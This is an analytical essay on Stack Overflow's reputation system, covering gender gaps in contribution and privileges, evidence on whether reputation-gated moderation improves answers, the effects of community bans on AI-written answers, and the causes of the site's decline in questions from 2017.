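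## Who reaches the top of the ladder, and who does not?

The people who cast those close votes are overwhelmingly men. The exact proportion is uncertain because Stack Overflow profiles don't record gender. The company asked about gender in its annual developer survey from 2015 to 2022, then dropped the question for privacy reasons (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, *Gender Disparities in Stack Overflow’s Community-Based Question Answering*, 2026). Most other figures come from researchers who guess users' gender from their names.

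### How many women are there?

Women seem to make up a smaller share of the site's contributors than of its visitors. *Paradise Unplugged*, a 2016 paper by Ford, Smith and colleagues, cited research published in 2013 in which women were 20 percent of visitors, and the company's 2015 survey, in which they were 5.8 percent of active contributors. The company said its internal figures suggested a somewhat milder imbalance.

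Three later studies counted names at different stages of participation. *Identity-Based Signals and E-Mentorship to Support Engagement in Online Programming Communities* (Ford, 2019) covers everyone who had registered. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018) covers users with at least 100 points. *Trouble in Programmer’s Paradise* (Brooke, 2021) covers people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had exchanged posts or comments with one another.

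| Group | Share of women | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 20% | Published 2013 | Ford and colleagues |
| Registered users | 14.5% | To September 2016 | Ford |
| Connected users in three countries | 13% | To November 2019 | Brooke |
| People who had answered a question | 11% | 2008 to 2024 | Amendola and colleagues |
| Users with at least 100 points | 9.4%, before correction | About 2018 | May and colleagues |
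| Users with at least five posts | 7.2% | To July 2019 | Bachschi and colleagues |
| Survey respondents | 5.8% | 2015 | Ford and colleagues |
| Survey respondents | 7.6% | 2017 | May and colleagues |

*Trouble in programmer's paradise* (Brooke, 2021) reports that 91.5 percent of respondents to the 2020 survey were men, so at most 8.5 percent were women. The surveys cover only people who chose to respond, and most of the name-based figures leave out everyone whose gender the software couldn't guess, which was more than half of registered users.

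### Guessing gender from a username

Most of these studies used a program called genderComputer, which looks up a name in lists of first names by country. It treats Andrea as a woman's name in Britain and a man's in Italy, and it can decode a username like "w35l3y".

Errors in classifying gender distort the figures for women more than those for men because so few users are women. Suppose 70 of 1,000 users are women. If the program correctly labels 80 percent of the women and wrongly labels 3 percent of the men as women, the group it labels as women will contain 56 women and 28 men, so a third of the group will be men.

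The program that May and colleagues used to infer gender labelled 24,717 users as women and 238,150 as men. They checked 100 of each by hand and agreed with 97 of the labels for men but only 44 of the labels for women. Applying those rates to all the users lowers the share of women from 9.4 percent to between 4 and 7 percent, depending on how many of the users wrongly labelled as men were women. Amendola and colleagues found fewer errors, with about 80 percent of the labels for women correct.

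No program can identify women who hide their gender, such as one woman in Ford's survey who had presented herself as a man on Stack Overflow. Software that guesses gender from names is also less accurate for non-Western names, and most of the studies sort everyone into two genders.

None of these studies gives the share of women among users who can close or delete posts, but it can be roughly estimated. Among users with at least 100 points, women's average score is 55 percent of men's, and their median score is 73 percent of men's. Each time a score threshold triples, the number of users who reach it falls to about a third, so women should be roughly 55 to 73 percent as likely as men to pass a high threshold. If women are 4 to 7 percent of users with at least 100 points, they are about 2 to 5 percent of users with at least 3,000.

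### Where the reputation gap comes from

To get a cleaner sample, May and colleagues kept only people whose gender two programs classified the same way. That left 10,571 women, and the researchers randomly picked the same number of men. Further hand checks confirmed 84 percent of the women's labels and 96 percent of the men's.

| Average per user | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 942 | 1,703 |
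| Answers written | 19.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions asked | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Upvotes cast | 115 | 170 |
| Age of account, in days | 1,718 | 1,925 |

They then divided the gap into two parts with a method that economists use to study wages. In simplified notation,

$$\bar{y}_M - \bar{y}_W = (\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_W)\,\beta + \left[\bar{x}_M(\beta_M - \beta) + \bar{x}_W(\beta - \beta_W)\right]$$

where $y$ is the logarithm of reputation, $x$ stands for characteristics such as the number of answers, and $\beta$ is the reward for each characteristic, estimated for everyone together ($\beta$), for men ($\beta_M$) and for women ($\beta_W$). The first term is the part of the gap that exists because men and women do different things. The bracket is the part that exists because they get different rewards for the same things.

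The first part made up 89 percent of the gap. The number of answers accounted for 75 percent and the age of the account for 22 percent. These add up to more than 89 percent because other differences, presumably including the larger number of questions women asked, narrow the gap. The advantage of joining early therefore partly favors men, whose accounts were about seven months older on average.

The remaining 11 percent comes from different rewards. A separate model in the paper suggests that the difference depends on how much people write. An otherwise similar man and woman have the same expected reputation, by the model's coefficients, when each has written about seven answers. At 100 answers, the man's expected reputation is about 40 percent higher.

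May and colleagues suggest that the 11 percent may reflect discrimination, and that discrimination therefore plays a limited role, but their data don't firmly support either conclusion. They did not measure answer quality, so men's answers may have been better or on more popular subjects. The 89 percent can also include the effects of unfair treatment. If a woman stops answering after a few harsh comments, her small number of answers counts as an explained difference. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up before reaching 100 points.

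### How a neutral rule favours one style

The scoring rules don't mention gender, but women ask more questions and write fewer answers than men, and before the 2019 change, an upvote on a question earned half as many points as an upvote on an answer. If two users had each received 320 upvotes, the one with more of them on questions would have earned fewer points, ignoring downvotes, accepted answers and the daily cap.

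| | Mostly asks | Mostly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on questions | 280 | 40 |
| Upvotes on answers | 40 | 280 |
| Reputation under the old rule | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Reputation under the current rule | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Other users had approved of both users' posts equally often, but under the old rule only the second user could vote to close questions, including the first user's. The first user couldn't even edit a post without review.

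The current rule removes this difference, but acceptances still favor the second user. If askers accept 60 of the second user's answers, that user gains 900 points. The first user gains only 2 points for each answer they accept, or 120 points for accepting 60.

The company's old argument that answers are worth more than questions makes sense if reputation is meant to measure technical knowledge, but less sense if reputation determines who can close questions. Someone with 280 upvotes on their questions has shown that they can write good ones, which is at least as relevant to judging other people's questions as technical knowledge is.

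Before the company changed the rule, May and colleagues recalculated everyone's score with question upvotes worth 10 points. Women's average rose from 55 to 71 percent of men's, and the median woman went from 27 percent below the median man to 16 percent above. The gap in averages shrank by about a third, less than the half stated in the paper's abstract. Men stayed ahead on average because the highest scores come mostly from answers. The top tenth of users by reputation had written 68 percent of the answers but asked 28 percent of the questions.

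The recalculation assumes that nobody would behave differently under the new rule. In Amendola and colleagues' data, which run to 2024, women averaged 973 points, 64 percent of the men's average of 1,529. The data include only people who had answered a question since 2017, so the result isn't a clean test of the prediction, but the gap clearly persisted after the rule changed.

### What stops people from contributing

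Ford and colleagues first interviewed 22 women, including students who had never posted and one of the site's 100 highest scorers. They identified 14 barriers, counting a barrier only if two researchers had found it independently and at least two of the women had described it. They then asked 134 women and 1,336 men how strongly they agreed that each barrier kept them from contributing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

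Comparing so many ratings will turn up some differences by chance, so the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0012. Women rated five barriers significantly higher than men did. The table shows those five and five of the others.

| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it | Women's median | Men's median | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the site's features | 11 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
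| Feeling unqualified | 13 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Intimidating size of the community | 9 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Discomfort with strangers | 9 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Feeling that posting is slacking at work | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Fear of negative feedback | 18 | 4 | 3 | No (p = 0.004) |
| Stripping a problem down to something they can post | 20 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Lack of time | 17 | 4 | 4 | No |
| No easy questions left to answer | 10 | 4 | 4 | No |
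| Pressure to research before asking | 9 | 4 | 4 | No |

Women and men can differ significantly on a barrier that isn't important. For example, the median woman disagreed that discomfort with strangers held her back, and men disagreed more strongly. Both sexes reported most of the highest-rated barriers. Fear of negative feedback, which 18 of the 22 interviewees raised, narrowly missed the threshold, but many men feared it too, and their most common rating was 5.

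Gender may not explain some of the five differences. People without an account also rated four of the five items significantly higher, all except slacking. People who weren't full-time developers were more likely to feel unqualified. If more of the women were students or had no account, that would explain part of the gap. The researchers compared one characteristic at a time and acknowledge that gender alone may not explain the differences.

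The interviews show more clearly what the ratings mean in practice. One woman described comments that weren't exactly offensive but made her feel she was "walking into a boy's club". She didn't want to post more questions after that. Such comments are harder to moderate than the rude ones the company set out to count, because each one may be within the rules.

### Does it help to see other women?

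Ford, Harkins and Parnin, in *Someone Like Me* (2017), looked at whether women were more active after meeting other women on the site. They chose 1,000 women at random from those who had asked more than one question. Of these, 452 had at least one other woman take part in the discussion of their first question, and 548 had none.

The first group posted again sooner, but the difference was small. Ford, whose dissertation reprints the study, puts it at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in reputation or badges.

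This is weak evidence that seeing other women raises participation. The study only included people who came back, so it can't show whether more women return. A question that gets many replies is also more likely to get one from a woman, and the asker may come back sooner because of the number of replies.

Other studies do find that women interact with one another more than chance would predict. In Brooke's network, 14 percent of the contacts of users with feminine names also had feminine names, compared with 8 percent for users with masculine names. Among questions that both men and women had answered, Amendola and colleagues found that women answered other women's questions 19 to 32 percent more often than expected, while men showed almost no preference. Shared interests could explain some of this. In May and colleagues' balanced sample, women made up 55 percent of the users who posted mainly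 about Android and 45 percent of those who posted mainly about Ruby.

### Country, language and age

These studies cover other characteristics much less thoroughly. Ford reports, based on developer surveys, that about 70 percent of contributors to online programming communities were white or of European descent, and that about a third had less than five years' experience. Brooke limited the analysis to three countries with similar ideas about gender, so it can't compare countries. Brooke does cite earlier research in which users' location affected how others rated their posts.

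None of the studies breaks reputation down by users' first language or age. Account age is no substitute for a user's age, since older programmers can have new accounts.

### Which explanation fits best?

Most visitors are men because most people in the profession are men. May and colleagues report that women held 25 percent of computing jobs in the United States in 2015, and Ford and colleagues report that women were about 20 percent of software engineers there. These figures are close to women's share of visitors, although Stack Overflow's audience is worldwide. The make-up of the profession doesn't explain why women's share of contributors is so much lower.

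Programming experience may explain some of the rest. In the company's 2015 survey, women who code were nearly twice as likely as men to have been programming for less than two years. Beginners have more questions and less knowledge to draw on when answering other people's. May and colleagues accounted for how long people had been on the site but not how long they had been programming, so part of the apparent difference between women and men could be due to programming experience.

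There is less support for free time as an explanation. Women often do more of the work at home, but women and men in Ford's survey rated lack of time almost the same. Lack of time could still matter, because people with very little of it probably don't answer surveys either.

Self-selection is harder to judge. May and colleagues suggest that men are generally more competitive and so thrive on a site that keeps score. Brooke objects that this blames women's exclusion on their own behaviour. The objection has force, because when a woman chooses not to post after watching others get harsh replies, other users' conduct is part of the reason for her choice.

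Studies disagree about whether gender bias affects how answers are judged. Brooke studied 560,106 users and found that answers under feminine names received lower scores even though they showed more effort. Amendola and colleagues found no gender bias in which answers askers accept. They had five language models rank men's and women's answers to the same questions without seeing the names. Askers accepted a man's answer when the model ranked a woman's higher about as often as they did the reverse, and the two rates never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. If askers favoured men, the first case would have been much more common.

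Even the best model matched human raters on only 76 percent of the questions it could rank consistently, and errors like that could hide a small bias. More importantly, one person decides which answer to accept, while most reputation comes from other users' votes. Men's answers still had higher average scores in this study, 2.04 against 1.69. That could be bias, or men's answers may have been older and had more time to collect votes.

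Displaying reputation could also help perpetuate an existing gap in reputation between men and women. When askers chose between a man's answer and a woman's, people whose answers were accepted averaged 71,137 points, compared with 44,485 for those whose answers were not. High scorers may write better answers. But if askers trust the score itself, men benefit more often, even when askers don't look at the name.

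On present evidence, the reputation gap between men and women comes far more from how many answers they write than from unequal votes for the same answers. Experience and discouragement are both plausible reasons why women write fewer answers, but we can't tell from the studies how much each contributes. The company could test directly for voting bias by hiding names and scores from a random half of voters and checking whether women's answers did better with that half.

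## Do gated sites give better answers than open ones?

Reputation gating gives the strongest powers on Stack Overflow to a small, mostly male group that includes many early members. That might be justified if it produced better answers. Comparing gated sites with open ones should help show whether it does, but sites can be open in two opposite ways. On some, ordinary users can't change or remove anyone else's posts, however long they have been members, while on others anyone can.

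In *Delegation as Incentive for Public Good Provision*, Bregolin (2025) gives Facebook and Wikipedia as the two extremes of user control. Facebook users can only flag posts for paid moderators, while any visitor to Wikipedia can rewrite an article. The main question-and-answer sites lie between these extremes or close to one of them.

| Site | Who can change or remove other people's posts | What points unlock |
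|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (shut down in 2021) | The company, acting on users' reports | Higher daily limits on a user's own activity |
| Quora | Mainly the company, acting on users' reports | Nothing comparable to the privilege ladder |
| Reddit's programming forums | Each forum's volunteer moderators, who can act alone | In some forums, the right to post |
| Wikipedia's Reference Desk | Anyone can edit | There are no points |
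| Stack Exchange | High-reputation users, elected moderators and staff | The privilege ladder |
| MathOverflow | The same groups as on other Stack Exchange sites | The privilege ladder |

Reddit's forums are gated too, but by appointment, with a forum's founder or existing moderators choosing new moderators. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, ties privileges to reputation as Stack Overflow does, so if its answers are better than Stack Overflow's, gating can't be the reason. The most likely reason would be that so many of its members are professional mathematicians.

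### Putting questions to several sites

*Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites* (Harper, Raban and colleagues, 2008), the best-known comparison, reports a controlled field study of paid, free and library services, published the year Stack Overflow opened. According to the University of Minnesota's announcement, *Study finds you get what you pay for with online Q&A sites* (2008), the researchers posted 126 questions and had a panel judge the answers. Google Answers, where askers paid a fee, gave the best answers when the fee was $10 or more. Yahoo Answers, which was free and let anyone reply, did as well as Google Answers at $3 and better than reference librarians and a site where askers put their question to a single expert.

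That result counts against restricting who may answer. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, attributed it to the larger number of people who saw each question on Yahoo. But Stack Exchange lets almost anyone answer. It reserves its high thresholds for editing, closing and deleting, and the study didn't test those restrictions.

The finding about price is also less certain than the announcement's title suggests. Chen, Ho and Kim (*Knowledge Market Design*, 2008) posted real library reference questions on Google Answers at different prices. Higher prices led to significantly longer answers but not better ones. Answerers with higher reputations did write better answers.

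In *Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites* (2010), Pnina Shachaf compared four volunteer sites using a sample of 1,522 questions. Shachaf judged all the replies to a question together, checking whether they were accurate, complete and verifiable (pointed to a source). Later research often cites a journal article on the same comparison, *A Comparative Assessment of Answer Quality on Four Question Answering Sites* (2011), under the author's other surname, Fichman. The last column below multiplies the first two to estimate an asker's chance of getting an accurate answer.

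| Site | Questions that got an answer | Accurate | Complete | Verifiable | Accurate, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's Reference Desk | 96% | 56% | 63% | 76% | 54% |
| Askville (owned by Amazon) | 74% | 47% | 84% | 43% | 35% |
| Yahoo Answers | 85% | 32% | 75% | 25% | 27% |
| WikiAnswers | 16% | 53% | 77% | 6% | 9% |

The Reference Desk, which has no points and lets anyone edit, gave the most accurate but least complete answers. Shachaf suggests that its volunteers identify with Wikipedia as a whole, where accuracy and sources are constant concerns, and that they write their own rules. So a site can get relatively accurate answers without reputation-gated privileges if its members already share strong habits.

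The comparison has several weaknesses. The Reference Desk sample has only 77 questions, from April 2007, while the other three samples come from a single day in September 2008. The sites also received different questions. If more of Yahoo's questions asked for opinions or advice, fewer of them could be answered accurately.

The significance tests also look wrong, but correcting them strengthens the result. Shachaf reports p-values of 0.07 for accuracy and 0.74 for completeness from tests with one degree of freedom, but a comparison of four sites should have three. If each percentage stands for 100 answers, as the paper's tests seem to assume, a standard chi-squared test gives p-values of about 0.003 and 0.007. So the sites probably differed in both accuracy and completeness.

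In *So Fast so Good*, Chua and Banerjee controlled much better for the questions. In 2011 they took 100 questions from each of six sites, three English and three Chinese, and posted each set on the other five, translating where necessary. Any two sites therefore shared 400 of their 500 questions. On most of the sites, the researchers hit a daily limit and had to answer other people's questions to earn enough points to continue.

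Three trained raters scored the 5,356 answers from 1 to 5, averaging marks for content, emotional support, and how well the answer helped the asker understand. Average quality varied little, from 3.76 on the Chinese site Soso Wenwen to 4.02 on WikiAnswers. The share of questions that got an answer within four days varied much more, from 27 percent on WikiAnswers to 88 percent on Yahoo Answers. For similar questions, the choice of site mattered much more for whether anyone replied than for how good the reply was. But the scores mix correctness with friendliness, and the study didn't include a Stack Exchange site.

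### Why Stack Overflow answered so fast

Speed contributed a lot to Stack Overflow's early reputation. In *Design Lessons from the Fastest Q&A Site in the West* (2011), Mamykina, Manoim and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of its questions on expert topics got an answer, in a median time of 11 minutes. Chua and Banerjee found that answers on Yahoo Answers took 371 minutes on average. These times are not directly comparable, because a few answers that arrive days later can raise an average a lot but barely change a median. The 92 percent may also be too high if deleted questions were missing from the data.

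Drawing on the site's records and interviews, Mamykina and colleagues gave much of the credit for its success to the founders, who were highly visible on the site and worked with its users every day. They argued that the software's design was not the main reason. The founders' blogs also brought in many capable answerers from the start. Another site could adopt the same privilege ladder without having founders like these, so the model is hard to copy.

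Points probably encouraged fast answers too, because an early answer has more time to collect votes. But they reward speed only indirectly. *Understanding the Drivers for Fast Answers in Technical Q&A Websites* (2017) reports tens of thousands of Stack Exchange questions that waited more than a week for an answer the asker accepted.

Chua and Banerjee found almost no correlation between speed and quality across all answers. But when a question got three or more answers, the first arrived after 388 minutes on average and the best after 693. An asker who accepts the first workable answer may therefore miss a better one later that day.

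### Separating the gate from everything else

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of gating. Programmers can check an answer by running its code, but someone asking for relationship advice can't. Sites also differ in how skilled their members are, how many readers search engines send them and how many staff they pay. Bregolin notes that Facebook had about 15,000 paid moderators in 2020.

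Studies of wikis come closer to answering this question, because they compare the same site before and after it restricted editing. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) covers 136 wikis that stopped accepting edits from people without an account. In a typical wiki, the number of new accounts making a first edit rose from 6.6 to 8.1 a week. Over eight weeks, the number of reverted edits fell to 23 percent of the predicted level. But most of the contributions that the rule deterred were good ones, and even people who already had accounts contributed less.

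Seventeen language editions of Wikipedia began holding back changes by untrusted users until someone had checked them, a system much like Stack Overflow's review of suggested edits. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) found that this hid much of the vandalism from readers. It didn't clearly improve the quality of what people submitted over the long term, and it slightly reduced newcomers' retention.

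Stack Overflow's review of suggested edits stopped roughly 120,000 to 150,000 harmful edits over twelve years, or 3 to 4 percent of all suggestions. This estimate multiplies the rejection rate in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* by the share of rejected edits that were harmful. Without review, these edits would have appeared at once and stayed until somebody noticed. To catch them, reviewers also had to check more than three million edits that they ended up accepting. The estimate leaves out harmful edits that reviewers let through, and vandals who didn't try because they knew somebody would check.

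Bregolin's study comes closest to isolating the effect of a Stack Exchange reputation threshold. It uses data from English Language Learners, the network's site for people studying English, to compare users' behaviour on either side of the score needed to edit without approval. Once users had this privilege, they were more likely to edit at all, and they edited more. When the site raised the threshold, users who lost the privilege edited less.

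To predict what other thresholds would do, Bregolin modelled how users decide each week how much to answer and edit. The model divides them into a committed fifth, who keep contributing for a long time, and a larger group of enthusiasts, who do more at first but tend to drop out. In a 150-week simulation, the site got the most contributions, and the best ones, with no threshold. Editing privileges made users keener to answer as well, and with a threshold, committed users waited longer for those privileges than enthusiasts did. The two groups' edits did not differ significantly in quality, so a threshold did little to select better editors.

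This is a serious argument against high thresholds, but it doesn't support abolishing thresholds altogether. The model was trained on data from people who had joined and contributed on a gated site. The gate's main purpose is to keep out vandals, and the model can't predict from that data how many would turn up if anyone could edit.

The prospect of earning a privilege seems to matter less than having one. In Jiang's experiment, an extra upvote led people to write more answers whether it took them past a threshold or only closer to one, and the effect was slightly larger when it only brought them closer. Their later answers were neither better nor worse. *Good Question!* found that an upvote had no greater effect on askers when it took them past 15 points, the score at which they can upvote others.

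### A test the network has already half run

When a Stack Exchange site left its trial phase, the reputation scores needed to close questions and edit posts directly normally rose to the full level. *Comparison of Stack Exchange privileges before and after graduation* (schas002, 2016) lists similar jumps for lesser powers, such as creating a new tag, which went from 150 to 1,500. On the day of the change, many people lost the ability to close and directly edit, although their skill had not changed.

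Simply comparing answers before and after would be misleading. Sites graduated when they were doing well, partly because the company waited for enough users with high scores. Graduation could also bring a new visual design and the first moderator elections. To separate these, a researcher could use the fact that some sites lost many of their active curators and others hardly any. One suitable model is

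$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \theta_t + \lambda G_{st} + \beta L_s G_{st} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

where $Y_{st}$ is the quality of answers on site $s$ in month $t$, $\alpha_s$ and $\theta_t$ allow for lasting differences between sites and for changes that affect the whole network, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is random variation. $G_{st}$ is 1 after graduation and 0 before. $L_s$ is the share of the site's closing and editing in the previous year that came from people who then lost those powers. The coefficient $\lambda$ captures whatever else graduation brings, and $\beta$ measures the effect of losing curators. If $\beta$ is negative, the larger group had been making answers better.

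The sites that kept their low thresholds when they left their trial phase in 2019 and 2021 would be useful here because their $L_s$ is zero. Experts would have to judge the answers without seeing the votes, because a change in who votes or edits could otherwise look like a change in quality.

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing answers on gated and open sites. The threshold change in Bregolin's data may well be a graduation, since graduation doubles the reputation needed to edit. But Bregolin uses the change to study how much people edit, and data from one site can't show what happens to answers across the network.

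### What happened when communities banned AI-written answers

The best recent evidence on strict curation comes from a content rule rather than a reputation threshold. By April 2023, eighteen Stack Exchange communities had banned answers written by AI, a policy that later became part of a dispute between moderators and the company. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen of these communities with 85 similar ones that had no ban, from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

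| Estimated effect of the ban | All communities | Outside science and technology | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per week | +13% | +22% | No clear change |
| Answers per question | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 percentage points | −6.7 points | No clear change |

The drop of 3.3 points is a decline of about a fifth, because only about 17 percent of questions had been getting an accepted answer within eight hours. Even with the rise in questions, this implies that roughly 9 percent fewer questions a week were resolved in that time.

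The effects are less certain across all communities than outside science and technology. Using a method better suited to bans that start on different dates, Ma and colleagues found no significant effect overall. Outside science and technology, however, questions still rose by about 17 percent and quick acceptances fell by 11 points. They also cite a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng, mostly of Stack Overflow, which found that both questions and answers declined after the ban. The evidence for a programming site therefore ranges from no change to a decline.

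To find out why communities responded differently, the researchers had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 older questions, using the accepted answers as a guide. The average rating was 3.4 out of 5. The number of questions rose only in communities where ChatGPT did relatively badly, perhaps because people there put more value on a promise of human answers. Quick acceptances fell only where ChatGPT did relatively well, which suggests that the ban deprived those communities of some useful answers.

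Removing AI answers probably explains only part of the fall. The researchers' detection program classed 3.6 percent of answers as AI-written. If askers had accepted those as often as any others, deleting all of them would have lowered the quick acceptance rate by only about 0.6 points. The effect would have been larger if askers accepted AI answers especially quickly or if the program missed many of them. After the ban, questions and answers outside science and technology also became longer and more subjective, and those answers may have taken more time to write.

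The study doesn't measure whether answers became more accurate, which was one of the main aims of the bans. An asker may accept a fluent wrong answer within minutes, so a lower acceptance rate could be an improvement. The results also concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, and today's models would make far fewer mistakes. Elected moderators enforced the bans with the help of detection software, so the study provides evidence about strict rules but little about whether reputation is a good way to choose who enforces them.

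### What voting can do without the gate

A site hardly needs to restrict voting. It can let every registered user vote and still list the best-liked answers first, which gives readers much of what they want from a page. How well this works depends on whether voters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. On Yahoo Answers and Askville, the asker or a community vote picked a "best answer", and Shachaf assessed these separately. The best answers were accurate 37 percent of the time on Yahoo and 50 percent on Askville, compared with 32 and 47 percent for all the replies to a question taken together. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yahoo's best answers were also less complete, and only 9 percent of them gave a source. Programmers who can test an answer would probably choose better.

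Votes can't correct a mistake in a popular answer, link forty versions of a question to one page, or remove spam, however good the voters are. A reputation threshold gives a site thousands of unpaid users who can do these things, and keeps out most people who would abuse the power. This is the most plausible way gating could improve quality, but it doesn't require thresholds as high as Stack Overflow's. Reviewers already accept 94 percent of the edits suggested by users with 1,201 to 1,400 points, so making those users wait until 2,000 to edit without review prevents few bad edits.

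The case for gating the power to close questions is weaker. Curators expect experts to write better answers when they have fewer bad questions to sort through. They may be right, but none of these studies tests this. The bad questions in Vargo's sample got nearly complete answers, and closing them sooner would have prevented some of those answers. A site that relied on voting alone would probably have more repetition and outdated advice, but present evidence gives no good reason to think its best answers would be less accurate.

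## Why did questions on Stack Overflow fall before ChatGPT?

Strict closing may have reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow, even if it did little for the quality of answers. According to public counts, the site received 38 percent fewer questions in the twelve months to November 2022 than in 2016, its busiest year. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that twelve-month period. Many former users blame the people who closed their questions. Others think programmers had already asked most of what they needed to ask, or had found friendlier places to ask it.

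### The monthly counts

Anyone can count the site's questions by querying its public database. In *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, hopeseekr, a contributor with over 23,000 points, published the count for every month since July 2008. The table shows totals of these monthly counts.

| Year | Questions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 (from July) | 51,517 | |
| 2009 | 304,719 | |
| 2010 | 676,181 | +122% |
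| 2011 | 1,161,500 | +72% |
| 2012 | 1,586,496 | +37% |
| 2013 | 1,983,836 | +25% |
| 2014 | 2,082,432 | +5% |
| 2015 | 2,142,464 | +3% |
| 2016 | 2,145,644 | 0% |
| 2017 | 2,057,120 | −4% |
| 2018 | 1,835,639 | −11% |
| 2019 | 1,719,060 | −6% |
| 2020 | 1,814,741 | +6% |
| 2021 | 1,507,101 | −17% |
| 2022 (to November) | 1,226,544 | −12% on the same months of 2021 |

The number of new questions nearly stopped growing in 2014, stayed slightly above two million a year until 2017, and then fell. The busiest month was March 2014, with 203,607 questions in this count and about 207,000 in two later ones. Between November 2014 and November 2022, the monthly number fell 34 percent, to 108,563. Measuring the fall from March 2014 would exaggerate it, because March has been the busiest month in most years since 2014.

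Writers date the start of the fall anywhere from 2014 to 2020. *StackOverflow's Decline* (2025) puts it in 2017. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, which takes its figures from the site's official data service, puts it in March 2018, when questions were down 14.2 percent on a year earlier. DevClass' *Coding help on StackOverflow dives as AI assistants rise* treats the numbers as fairly stable until 2020. hopeseekr's monthly counts support 2017, since each of the 28 months from August of that year had fewer questions than the same month a year before.

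The pandemic interrupted the fall. Between February and May 2020, the monthly number of questions rose by 28 percent, to 182,361. The steep drop that followed was largely the end of this surge. The number of questions asked from July to November fell by about 9 percent a year between 2019 and 2021, and by 9 percent again in 2022, which was somewhat faster than before the pandemic.

### What the public counts leave out

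Like the published data behind the closure counts, these figures leave out deleted questions. If people asked $A_t$ questions in month $t$, and a share $d_t$ of them has since disappeared, the public count is

$$Q_t = A_t\,(1 - d_t)$$

So if the deleted share rises over time, the public count falls faster than the number of questions people actually ask.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) argues that the bias runs the other way. Older questions have had more years to be deleted, so the early months should be the most understated and the true fall steeper than it looks. The counts suggest otherwise. Between hopeseekr's query in January 2025 and the one PPC Land reports from August 2026, the figure for December 2024 shrank from 25,566 to 17,938, while the totals for 2016 and 2018 grew by about 2 percent, presumably because the site restored some deleted questions.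 Questions seem to be deleted mainly while they are young, so how much a month is understated depends on how much the site was deleting at the time.

The share of questions missing from the public count has probably risen. In 2013 the company said it was receiving over 7,000 questions a day, but the public count for that year now averages about 5,400 a day, so roughly a fifth are missing. In *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, Oh reports 6,866 questions for December 2025, including deleted ones. Only 3,314 of them were still in the public count eight months later.

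Nobody seems to have published the deleted share for the years in between. Oh describes Stack Overflow as near its peak during the pandemic, and jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI, but the company's still kicking*, says a chart that includes deleted questions peaks then. jpluimers misdates the pandemic, so the description is weak evidence for more precise timing. A pandemic peak is quite possible. If a fifth of the questions from March 2014 and 28 percent of those from May 2020 are missing, people asked about the same number in both months. If the deleted share rose from 20 to 28 percent between 2016 and 2022, people asked about 31 percent fewer questions, not 38 percent.

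That still leaves a large fall to explain. The usual explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Stricter and faster closing | Questions fall after closing gets easier, and sites that close more lose more |
| Saturation (the common questions already have answers) | Growth slows, new questions attract fewer readers, and new technologies still draw questions |
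| Overloaded answerers | Answers per question fall first, then recover once there are fewer questions |
| Rivals such as Reddit, Discord, GitHub and video | Questions fall as a rival grows, starting with the subjects it serves best |
| Weak investment in the product | All sites on the same software suffer |

### Did better moderation tools start the fall in 2014?

The most widely repeated account comes from Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), he writes that questions started to decline in 2014, when Stack Overflow "significantly improved moderator efficiency" and began closing more questions faster. He doesn't name the tools moderators used or give figures for closed questions. Besides the timing, his only evidence is his memory that moderators seemed to be on a power trip and that he stopped asking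 questions around then. Four months earlier, in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025), he had dated the growing criticism of moderation to 2018 and the steady decline to June 2020.

The 2014 version spread anyway. Slashdot (2026) and *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* both repeat it as fact without adding any evidence.

The lasting fall in questions did not begin in 2014. Questions dropped by 25 percent between March and December of that year, but December is always quiet, and they dropped by 19 percent over the same months of 2016 and by 28 percent in 2017. By July 2015 the monthly count was back above 190,000, and both 2015 and 2016 had more questions than 2014.

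A weaker version of the claim fits better. The annual number of new questions rose by about 400,000 to 485,000 each year from 2011 to 2013, but by only 99,000 in 2014. Gold-badge holders also gained the power to close duplicates alone in 2014. But the best-documented jump in closing came earlier, in the ten months to June 2013, and users still asked 25 percent more questions in 2013 than in 2012.

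Closing was also still common in 2016, the site's busiest year. According to Curated SQL's *Analyzing The StackLite Dataset*, voters had closed over 10 percent of the questions asked that year. That is about twice the rate in the studies that leave out deleted questions, and that omission may explain the difference. Closing could still have slowly damaged the site's reputation, but in that case the date the tools were introduced does little to explain when questions fell.

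Better tools for curators could make the number of public questions level off without discouraging anyone from asking. If curators find and delete bad questions more efficiently, the public count no longer includes those questions, and growth appears to stop.

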